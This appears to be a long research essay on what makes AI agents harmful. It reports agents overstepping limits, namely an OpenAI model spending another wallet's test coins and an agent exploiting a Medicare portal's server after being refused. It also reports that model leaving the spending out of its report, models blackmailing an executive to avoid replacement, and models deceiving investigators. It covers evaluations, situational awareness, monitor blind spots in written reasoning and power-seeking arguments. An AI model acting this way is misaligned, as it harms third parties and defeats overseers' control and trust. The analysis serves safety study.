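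*Stored knowledge* is what a model can recall from training. *Search* retrieves text from outside sources, such as websites and scientific databases. *Discovery* is finding information inside the system where an agent is working, such as file names, saved passwords and internal documentation.

Stored knowledge is mostly general. A model's training data may show where programmers tend to keep passwords, but it can't include the password that one company created last week, so the agent has to discover it. The three kinds also depend on one another, since an agent that finds a long string of random characters can use it only if it recognises the string as a key.

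An agent can go from search to discovery during a task. It is searching an outside source while it reads a website's public pages, but if it gets into the non-public parts of the site, it is making discoveries inside somebody else's system.

### Why discussions of misuse concentrate on stored knowledge

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon already has the intent and can physically do the laboratory work, but may lack expertise, and the worry is that a model will provide it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites several developers who describe the risk this way. Anthropic's threshold, for instance, measures help given to a person. The company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

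An agent acting on its own can't physically do laboratory work, but it can run commands, which have to fit the particular system it is using. It can't work out from general knowledge of databases what a company's database is called or which key opens it. A human attacker could often include such details in the prompt, but when nobody has asked for an attack, the agent has to find them itself.

Hazardous knowledge is also a poor predictor of which model is more likely to act harmfully, because leading models differ little in their scores for it. OpenAI, for example, treats all three models in its GPT-5.6 family, including the two cheaper ones, as High capability in biological and chemical risk. Nearly every leading model now has hazardous knowledge, but some harms may still be impossible without it.

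### An experiment in keeping models ignorant

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether developers can prevent a model from learning about a dangerous subject by leaving the relevant text out of its training data. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

To build the filter, the researchers had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. The strictest version removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. A less strict version had a second model check the documents flagged in the final phase, and it removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents. The researchers preferred to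 remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed a good deal of harmless biology text.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. The questions are harmless in themselves but close to what someone would need to know to make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, though guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scored each answer separately, so models couldn't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline.

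The effect of filtering also lasted through fine-tuning, the further training that anyone can give a model with public weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and filtering still limited how much the models learned about the subject. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within several hundred steps. But 10,000 steps is still a small amount of computing, as each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker would find good data harder to get than computing time. The benchmark they used and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make.

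The researchers also tried mixing false biology into the training text, on the theory that a misinformed model would be even safer than an ignorant one. The method didn't work, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores.

The most important result for agents is that the filtered models answered biology questions well once the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. For this open-book test, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Experts would know the answers, but other people would find the questions easy only if they could read the abstract.

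The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The table shows how models with each safeguard performed on the biology questions.

| Safeguard | Nothing in the prompt | After long fine-tuning | Answer in the prompt | Fine-tuning plus answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Poorly | Poorly | Well | Well |
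| Circuit breaking | Poorly | Much better | Poorly | Well |
| Both | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Well |

### What search changes

Search puts text into an agent's prompt, so an agent with a search tool is in roughly the same position as a model taking the open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can supply the dangerous facts, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little to the risk of misuse.

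That reassurance doesn't apply to an agent acting on its own initiative, because no person has to want the information or look for it. The agent can immediately use any facts stored in its weights, and it may need only a few more steps to look up the rest.

However, the experiment doesn't show that search can fully make up for missing knowledge, because the models received the right passage and only had to read it. An agent has to detect that it lacks information, write a query and tell good sources from bad ones, all of which are harder when it has no background knowledge of the field. The test also asked for single facts, whereas a real project might require combining dozens of them.

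Filtering training data does not stop a model from discovering information while it runs. For example, filtering could not have removed a password that someone saved yesterday, because the password was never in the training data.

Filtering training data also seems to do little to reduce harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to push into harmful behaviour. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents but can develop tendencies without any precise knowledge. Training text can still shift those tendencies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding more text about misbehaving AI raised the rate at which models chose a misaligned action from 45% to 51% on questions related to the added text.

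The distinction between knowledge and propensity matters for two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in the autumn of 2026. In both, the agent knew or found everything it needed but misjudged what it was allowed to do.

### The cryptocurrency that belonged to somebody else

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The task included putting small programs, called smart contracts, on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. This requires a fee in test coins, which have no value outside testing. OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

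The model first tried services that hand out free test coins, without success. It then tried publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that gives full access to a wallet, and developers share some publicly for testing. The model checked 362 addresses and paid the fee from one that held enough.

The model probably knew from training that such phrases exist and what they open, but it had to look up which accounts currently held coins, because balances change. Neither piece of information was secret, since anyone can look up a balance on a public blockchain, and the unauthorised step was spending the money.

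Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* quotes the model's reasoning about whether using the funds was ethical. The model concluded "Fine" after judging the funds to be "effectively abandoned" and valueless.

The model made two mistakes. First, it inferred that nobody cared about the coins because anybody could take them. That may have been true, and some human developers would probably have thought the same, but an unlocked account can still have an owner. Second, the model treated the absence of harm as permission. OpenAI's report identifies this second mistake as the main lesson of the case.

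The incident caused almost no harm, so it is more useful as evidence about judgment than about damage. The same reasoning could do real damage if an agent misjudged what something was worth. The PocketOS agent made a similar mistake when it guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment.

The model's final report left out where the coins had come from. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes this as hiding the act. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes OpenAI as saying only that the model "did not disclose" it. The omission could have been concealment or a poor summary. OpenAI did not discover the spending until 25 September, three months later.

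### The statistics portal

On 18 June US time, eight days before the cryptocurrency incident, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then moved on to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

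The government's first account of the agent's contact with the Institute was milder. In September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agent's contact with it and two other bodies appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent obtained only public information from the Institute, but trying to get data that isn't public is not normal use, even when the attempt fails.

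The agent started with a routine request for statistics from the Medicare portal. When the portal refused some of the information, the agent found a weakness in the server and used it to get around the block. OpenAI later told the agency in charge that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

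The agent probably relied on general knowledge of how web servers work and fail. It had to discover the weakness in this particular server and then find the files behind it. It also needed the technical skill to exploit the weakness, so retrieval is only part of the explanation.

The Medicare agent's error of judgment differed from the cryptocurrency model's because the portal had already blocked it. The cryptocurrency model had no permission to spend the coins, but nothing had prevented it from doing so. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks were telling the Medicare agent "no" and that it hadn't accepted the answer. Mint reports that OpenAI said the model had trouble locating the information, but part of the reason was that the portal was not supposed to give it out.

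It is less clear whether the agent ever considered permission. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), but that doesn't settle the question. Refusals can also be ambiguous, because websites reject requests for typing errors and expired sessions as well as missing permissions. An agent that gave up at every error message would be useless, so it has to work out why a request was refused. An agent that looks for a weakness in the server has stopped treating the refusal as a possible limit on what it may do.

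OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, at an address for tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message until the next day. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion. The case shows that an agent can carry out such an intrusion, but it is weak evidence of how often agents do, especially since a successful intrusion can go unnoticed for months.

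### Is retrieval passive?

Retrieval can contribute to an agent's harmful actions, even though reading a file does not change it. Search engines have found documents for decades without attacking anybody, but an agent can also act on what it retrieves.

Stored knowledge, such as a chatbot's knowledge of how a poison works, mostly has no effect until somebody acts on what the chatbot writes. But an agent finds information by sending requests and running commands, and some of these change the system, as when the Medicare agent created a file on a government server.

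An agent can also do harm just by reading data. If the files on that server had been patient records, the patients would have lost their privacy as soon as the agent copied them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers who build agents, treats access to sensitive data as a consequential context, alongside transferring such data and making destructive changes.

The main problem with calling retrieval passive, though, is that what an agent finds can change what it is able to do. A password, unlike a list of files, gives the agent access as well as information. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agent used publicly exposed credentials to get into four more accounts at four other services. A developer who checks an agent's permissions at the start of a task may therefore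 not know what it can access an hour later.

OpenAI's responses to the two incidents are consistent with this, because they limited agents' access without changing their knowledge. OpenAI restricted live internet access and added monitoring in both cases, and it also strengthened isolation after the Medicare breach.

Retrieval can prevent harm too. The PocketOS agent might not have deleted the live database if it had first looked up what the command would remove. But looking up more facts would probably not have helped the cryptocurrency model, because the account's owner is unlikely to have written down whether strangers could spend the coins. When it ran out of ways to pay the fee, the model could have told OpenAI and asked what to do.

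## Does reasoning make harmful action more likely, or only more competent?

The OpenAI model considered in writing whether spending somebody else's test coins was ethical, then spent them. A model that acted without reasoning first might never have raised the question, but it might also never have thought of trying publicly known recovery phrases. The reasoning could have led the model to the act, made the model better at it, or had no effect on it. The incident alone can't show which, so the better evidence comes from simulations and training experiments.

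### How models learn to reason at length

Predicting the next word teaches a model to write an answer, but not necessarily to work one out. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how developers train models further. The model first learns to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. People then rank solutions that the model has produced, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The developer uses these predictions as rewards to train the first model to produce highly ranked solutions more often. In mathematics and programming, software can check solutions directly, so the model earns rewards only for correct ones.

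With this training, a model can use its written reasoning to store partial results, try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. Kempt and Lavie cite a theoretical result that intermediate steps let these networks solve every problem they could solve in a single step, and some that they couldn't. However, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that as models reasoned for longer, they stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests but became less accurate on some other tasks.

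Philosophers disagree about whether language models reason at all. Some argue that a system with no experience of the world cannot work out what causes what. Kempt and Lavie reply that imitating reasoning can itself be a form of reasoning, though a limited and brittle one. The dispute matters little for harm, because a command does the same damage whether or not the steps that led to it count as reasoning.

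Training rewards matter more, because software that checks only the final answer gives the same reward for a forbidden method as for a permitted one. Such training could therefore make a model more persistent and inventive without making it more careful about permission.

### Better means and different choices

Reasoning could help a model carry out a harmful act that it would have attempted anyway, for example by working out why its first attack failed. It could also change whether the model attempts harm at all, either by leading it to a harmful act that it would not have included in a quick answer or by steering it away from one.

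Huang and colleagues found higher motive scores when they switched written reasoning on in the same models. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in four Qwen3 models given harmful requests. Switching reasoning on raised the 32-billion-parameter model's share of harmful answers from about 8% to 23%, and its accuracy on mathematics problems from 12% to 43%. In another model, accuracy hardly changed (41.7% to 42.1%), but the share of harmful answers nearly doubled, from 7.4% to 14.1%. Greater competence therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase.

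In every case, a user asked for something harmful, so this is evidence about misuse. But it does suggest how reasoning can go wrong. The models' reasoning often focused on producing a detailed tutorial and left out the fact that its subject was illegal or dangerous.

The kind of reasoning the models were trained on also mattered. Yan and colleagues trained eight models on worked mathematics solutions that took shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of the first answer instead of checking it. All eight then gave harmful answers more often. When trained on solutions of similar length with the shortcuts removed, five of the eight gave harmful answers less often than before the training.

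### Simulated catastrophes

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent would choose a catastrophic action that nobody had requested. The agent made decisions for a fictional country at war or a fictional biology laboratory. Its goal was either to gain something, such as international awards, or to prevent something, such as a foreign invasion. The only catastrophic action available to it was a nuclear strike in the war scenarios and human gene-editing in the laboratory ones.

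A second model described what happened after each action, and the researchers set the chance of a bad outcome at 75%. The agent could ask a superior for permission to take the catastrophic action, but the superior always refused. A run ended when the agent took that action or after 30 rounds.

The experiment covered 14,400 runs across 12 models. The researchers used 4,800 runs to record whether the agent chose the catastrophe. The other 9,600 continued from runs in which an agent had done so without asking, and tested whether it would admit this to an investigator. Most models chose the catastrophe, at rates from 13% to 99%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused to act in the war scenarios.

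Xu and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on a separate reasoning test. Among the eight conventional models, the better reasoners tended to be safer. But the four models trained in long reasoning, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, had both high reasoning scores and unusually high rates of catastrophe. Across all the models, better reasoners were also more likely to go ahead after a refusal, to deceive the investigator and to blame someone else.

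This is fairly weak evidence that reasoning itself caused the harm. Every agent wrote out its thoughts before acting, so the experiment had no condition without reasoning. The four long-reasoning models also differed from the others in more than their reasoning. For example, their training may have put more weight on finishing tasks.

To explain the choices, Xu and colleagues propose that an agent picks the action with the highest total value:

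value = (*e₁* × *G₁*) + (*e₂* × *G₂*)

Here *e₁* is how well the action serves the task and *e₂* is how well it avoids harm, each on a scale from −1 to 1. *G₁* and *G₂* are the importance of those two goals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that completing the task and avoiding harm each have an importance of 1. Negotiating scores 0.6 for the task and 0 for avoiding harm, a total of 0.6. A nuclear strike scores 0.9 and −0.8, a total of 0.1. After several rounds of failed talks, the agent lowers its total for negotiating to −0.1. The strike now has the highest total, even though its scores haven't changed. If avoiding harm were twice as important, the strike would total −0.7 and the agent would keep negotiating.

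On this account, better reasoning improves an agent's estimates of what each action will achieve, while training and instructions largely determine how much weight the agent gives each goal. Whether more accurate estimates prevent harm or cause it depends on those weights. The formula is a hypothesis about the agents' behaviour, and it doesn't fit well with the finding that describing the task as more important had no clear effect on how often GPT-4o chose the catastrophe.

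The formula also shows why the agents' options matter. The researchers designed the task so that an agent could not fully complete it without causing harm. When they gave GPT-4o the option to stop, it chose the catastrophe significantly less often, though still frequently. Instructing it to get permission first reduced the rate to roughly 1% or less. The high rates in the main experiment are therefore better evidence of how agents behave with few options and loose rules than of how often they would cause a catastrophe in practice.

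### Blackmail, and how newer models respond

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in a similar way. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* describes the best-known scenario, in which an agent called Alex had access to a company's email. Alex learned that an executive, Kyle, planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the replacement.

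In their written reasoning, the models often described the harmful act as a strategy. Claude Sonnet 3.6 planned to tell Kyle's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated alert, so that he would face a personal crisis. In a more extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen. GPT-4.5 cancelled the call to the emergency services after reasoning that doing so was a "clear strategic necessity".

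The motive depended heavily on the situation. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models were just as capable as before, but none of them committed blackmail or helped with corporate espionage, except in one incident with Llama 4 Maverick. Blackmail also did not require special training in long reasoning. GPT-4.1, which did not have that training, blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs, compared with 79% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

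The results for newer models differ sharply between developers. *From 8B to Frontier*, a forum post about an independent rerun with 22 models, gives the later rates in this table. PYMNTS reported the earlier rates.

| Developer | Earlier model | Blackmail rate | Later model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 80% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
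| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% |

The two sets of rates are not exactly comparable (GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 91% in the rerun), but that discrepancy is small compared with the gap between 0% and 95%. All four later models reason well, so reasoning ability can't explain why two of them never blackmailed Kyle and the other two nearly always did. Differences in training are a more likely explanation.

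Models also sometimes considered a harmful option in their reasoning and rejected it. In the emergency scenario, GPT-5.5 considered exploiting Kyle's situation in 68% of its responses but never did so. But good results in one scenario don't guarantee good results in another. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed Kyle, apparently because it couldn't write a coherent threat, yet it leaked secrets in 49% of runs of the espionage scenario.

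The main objection to these tests is that they leave the agent almost no acceptable way to succeed. Anthropic wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that models turned to harm "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". This is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast. But agents have also caused harm outside these tests when they had an easy alternative. The cryptocurrency model and the Medicare agent could both have reported that they could not finish.

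### Wrong labels for a moral reason

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave models more options in a later experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused one, such as an instruction to help run a system for monitoring citizens. The correct label was always "non-compliant", even when the model had a good reason to refuse.

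In one version, the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to discourage similar refusals in future models. Claude Mythos Preview chose the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt instead said that developers would discourage the behavior in transcripts labeled "compliant", the rate fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

The researchers changed only the stated consequence of the label, so the judging models' response to that consequence must explain most of the difference. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of reasoning towards an unauthorised choice than the comparisons between different models. However, it did not vary the amount of reasoning, so it can't show whether a quick answer would have been more accurate.

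The judge could have objected openly, though most people would probably sympathise with a model that doesn't want future models to assist with surveillance. When Lynch and colleagues let the judge decline to choose a label, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell to 4.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was still 26.7%. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels in the original version, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable in general, because the researchers had selected transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

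### When reasoning reduces harmful choices

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models more honest. The researchers had models choose between an honest option and a deceptive one, where being honest meant losing something. In one example, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's analysis, and the employee would lose a pay rise by correcting the mistake. The researchers measured the model's preference either immediately or after it had reasoned, in some cases for a set length of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

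The models chose honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning. They were more likely to choose it with reasoning, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. This held across several model families. People tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

The arguments in the reasoning text don't fully explain the effect, since they often read like a balanced list of pros and cons. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, generating the answer again or adding random noise inside the network turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Reasoning may work the same way, by giving the model more chances to move from an unstable answer to a stable one.

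If so, reasoning could strengthen whatever tendency training has made most stable. That was honesty in these models, but it might be something else in a model trained differently. The experiment also tested recommendations in social dilemmas, so it's less informative about an agent that has spent hours on a task and is close to finishing it.

Developers can also train models to reason about rules before they act. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the models o3 and o4-mini this way. Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that the models learned to read and reason about a list of principles, including one against covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers counted an action as covert if the model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task.

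The rate of such behaviour fell from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, though Futurism quotes OpenAI as saying that "serious failures remained". The models often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that recognising this reduced the behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes its actions are real.

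The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasoning, because the models learned the rules too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* comes closer to separating the two. Anthropic first trained a model on examples in which an AI had the chance to do something harmful and didn't. This reduced the rate of harmful choices in its tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's thinking about its values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

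Anthropic achieved the same improvement with 28 times less training text by using another set of examples, which didn't resemble the tests. In them, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Anthropic also reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its version of the test. But doing well on a test doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, yet it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

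### Reasoning about oneself and others

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A model uses it when it behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. Evaluators can measure situational awareness by asking the model questions, such as which company made it or whether it can browse the web. They can also show it a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, or change the model's circumstances and see whether it acts differently.

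A good score on the questions may reflect memorised facts. Developers publish much about their models and often train them to state their own names. A model can recite these facts without connecting them to its present situation. Evaluators get better evidence from facts the model could not have learned in training, such as clues in a file about which computer it is running on.

The third method also has a weakness. In the rerun of the blackmail scenarios, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate was 24 percentage points lower when the model was told that a compliance team would review its actions than when told that nobody would. The model may have been trying to avoid getting caught. But as *From 8B to Frontier* acknowledges, it may also have read the mention of a compliance team as an instruction to behave.

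Reasoning and test recognition seem to be related. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models did. Counting how often models mention a test probably underestimates recognition, since a model may notice a test without writing that down. Anthropic researchers therefore suppressed the internal activity that represented the idea of being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Recognising the test thus seems to account for some of the model's good behaviour, though the model still refrained from blackmail in most cases.

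Theory of mind is a related ability, which psychologists often test with a story about a false belief. For example, a nurse leaves her keys in a drawer, and a colleague moves them to a shelf while she is away. To work out that she will look in the drawer, a model has to separate what she believes from what is true. But many textbooks and websites contain stories like this, so a model may get the right answer by following a familiar pattern. A better test changes a detail that matters, such as having the colleague message the nurse about the move. A model that still answers "the drawer" probably wasn't keeping track of her beliefs.

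In simulations by Xu and colleagues, different parties questioned GPT-4o about a catastrophic action it had taken. It lied, evaded the question or blamed somebody else 95.3% of the time when questioned by a gossip magazine or similar outlet, 70.6% by an international court and 43.7% by its own superior. Its answers clearly depended on who was asking, but that isn't enough to show that it inferred what each party believed, because it could have learned that people are more candid with their employers than with the press.

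In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, concluded that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. After the company dismissed its concerns and its email to outside auditors failed, the model reviewed which employees might help and described one of them, Jenny, as frightened but possibly willing to act. It then gave her evidence, told her which outside channels were open and helped her write an innocent-looking question for one of them.

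The model also warned Jenny about the risk to her job and told her she didn't have to do anything, so its reasoning about her wasn't purely manipulative. Still, understanding her state of mind gave it a way around a technical block, and an agent without that understanding might have stopped when the email failed.

### Does written reasoning show the real cause?

Much of this evidence relies on what models write before they act, which can be misleading even when it influences the result. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested how models behave under clearly misaligned reasoning by using extreme hints, some of which expressed hatred of humans. It found that models can act on such reasoning and then give explanations that look acceptable.

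A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its decision. Yuan and colleagues removed every sentence that revealed the decision, then asked another model to predict the decision from the remaining reasoning. Its predictions were right about 97% of the time for honest decisions but about 53% of the time for deceptive ones, barely better than chance. Someone monitoring these models by reading their reasoning would have missed many of the deceptive decisions.

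A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined reasoning models trained with rewards for incorrect advice. These models mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy persona", much more often than models rewarded for correct advice. Written reasoning can therefore contain useful warning signs, but the absence of such signs is poor evidence that a model is safe.

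Changing the circumstances is a more reliable way to learn why a model acted than taking its stated reasoning at face value. The labelling experiment is persuasive because the models' answers changed when the consequence mentioned in their reasoning changed. OpenAI could test the cryptocurrency model the same way by rerunning the task with a note that named the owner of the coins. If the model still spent them, its stated belief that they were "effectively abandoned" was probably not the reason.

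## Why do planning and sustained execution matter?

The cryptocurrency model took test coins only as a means to finish a coding job. According to a long-standing argument in AI safety, a system that plans will find resources useful for almost any goal, so it can do harm without having a harmful goal.

### The argument from planning

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument for systems with three properties:

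- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, engineering, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to represent what would happen if the system gained more computing power, for example, or if people tried to turn it off.

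A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves, but it models only the game, so it cannot plan to avoid being switched off.

For a system with all three properties, the argument has five steps:

1. In some circumstances, the system pursues an objective that its designers did not intend.
2. It chooses actions by predicting their consequences and picking those that serve the objective.
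3. Money, computing power, access and the ability to keep running help with almost any objective.
4. The system's model of the world is accurate enough for it to recognise this.
5. By default, then, some of its plans will involve gaining or keeping these things in ways that nobody intended.

Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means. His example of harm without power-seeking is an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, during certain storms, sends power to town A but not to town B. This would harm town B, but engineers could fix it. The danger would be much greater if the system also hacked into other computers to work out better routes for the electricity, or resisted engineers' attempts to disconnect it.

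Planning can lead a system from an ordinary goal to a harmful action that is not in its instructions, whereas fluency and knowledge mainly make an action more effective.

Simple AI systems have already learned to take control of resources without being directly rewarded for it. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide and seek in a simulated world. They were rewarded only for hiding or for finding the other team, yet they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps. It is unclear how much planning this involved, since trial and error could produce the same behaviour.

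### Objections to the argument

One objection is that many intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that most people don't try to build a billion-dollar company because the effort rarely succeeds, but that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. What people seek depends on what is easy to get, and a very capable system might find many things easy. Critics also object that human ambition comes from evolution, which AI systems don't share. But the argument relies on resources being useful, not on human psychology.

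A stronger objection is that training might teach a system never to consider such plans. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be delicate, because the system would have to keep overlooking options that it understands and that would serve its objective. Later evidence is mixed. In one set of simulations, training has apparently stopped newer Claude and GPT models from planning blackmail, but in 2026 agents from the same developers still took accounts, passwords and coins that weren't theirs.

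Carlsmith's full argument extends to the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2070. It also requires that people can afford to build such systems, have strong incentives to do so, find safe versions much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and fail to correct the problem in time. He put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. These are rough personal estimates, and the five steps above don't depend on them. Most of the uncertainty in the estimates is about people's choices and about alignment.

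But the five steps lead only to an attempt. Whether the attempt works depends on whether the system can carry out its plan.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

Carlsmith's definition covers both making and executing plans, and excludes a model that merely writes a plan on request. Other researchers separate the two abilities. For example, *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025) lists perceiving, planning and performing as distinct abilities a system needs to deceive.

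Long plans are fragile. Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*. Over 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in about 37% of its attempts, while an agent that is right 99.9% of the time completes it in about 90%.

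The same formula gives the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If *H* is that length, then *p^H* = 0.5, and taking logarithms gives

*H* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

This comes to 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. On a test with one step per question, the two agents would score 99% and 99.9%, so most people would consider them about equally good.

An agent can also get from 69 steps to 693 by noticing and repairing nine out of ten mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Its chance of an unrepaired mistake then falls from 1% per step to 0.1%. The table shows how much repair changes the result when the agent gets 1% of its steps wrong.

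| Share of mistakes repaired | Unrepaired mistakes per step | Success over 100 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| Nine in ten | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

The table assumes that a repair fully fixes a mistake and takes no extra steps. That is roughly true of a typing error in a program, but not of a deleted backup or an alarm that has already brought in a security team. An agent doing something forbidden probably risks more mistakes that are hard to repair, because people will try to stop it once they notice.

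On the other hand, harm doesn't always require the whole plan to succeed. The PocketOS agent did its damage with one command. And an agent, or many copies of it, can keep trying if failed attempts have no consequences. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed about 88% of the time. An agent that is too unreliable for an employer to trust may therefore still be dangerous.

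### What happens when models are given the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution by removing the need to plan. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because they supplied all the necessary knowledge and each step of the plan, any failure had to come from execution.

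All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the best of them, Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, its accuracy on the total fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no more knowledge at turn 15 than at turn 1.

The models also became less accurate as they went on, which the formula *pⁿ* doesn't account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the more often the model went wrong at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Making the models larger did not solve the problem.

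Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever mistakes the record of earlier turns contained. One possible explanation is that their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations. Their reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers, so another is that they worked on each turn afresh.

A further test measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If every addition were equally likely to go wrong, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540, a difference that a short test would not reveal.

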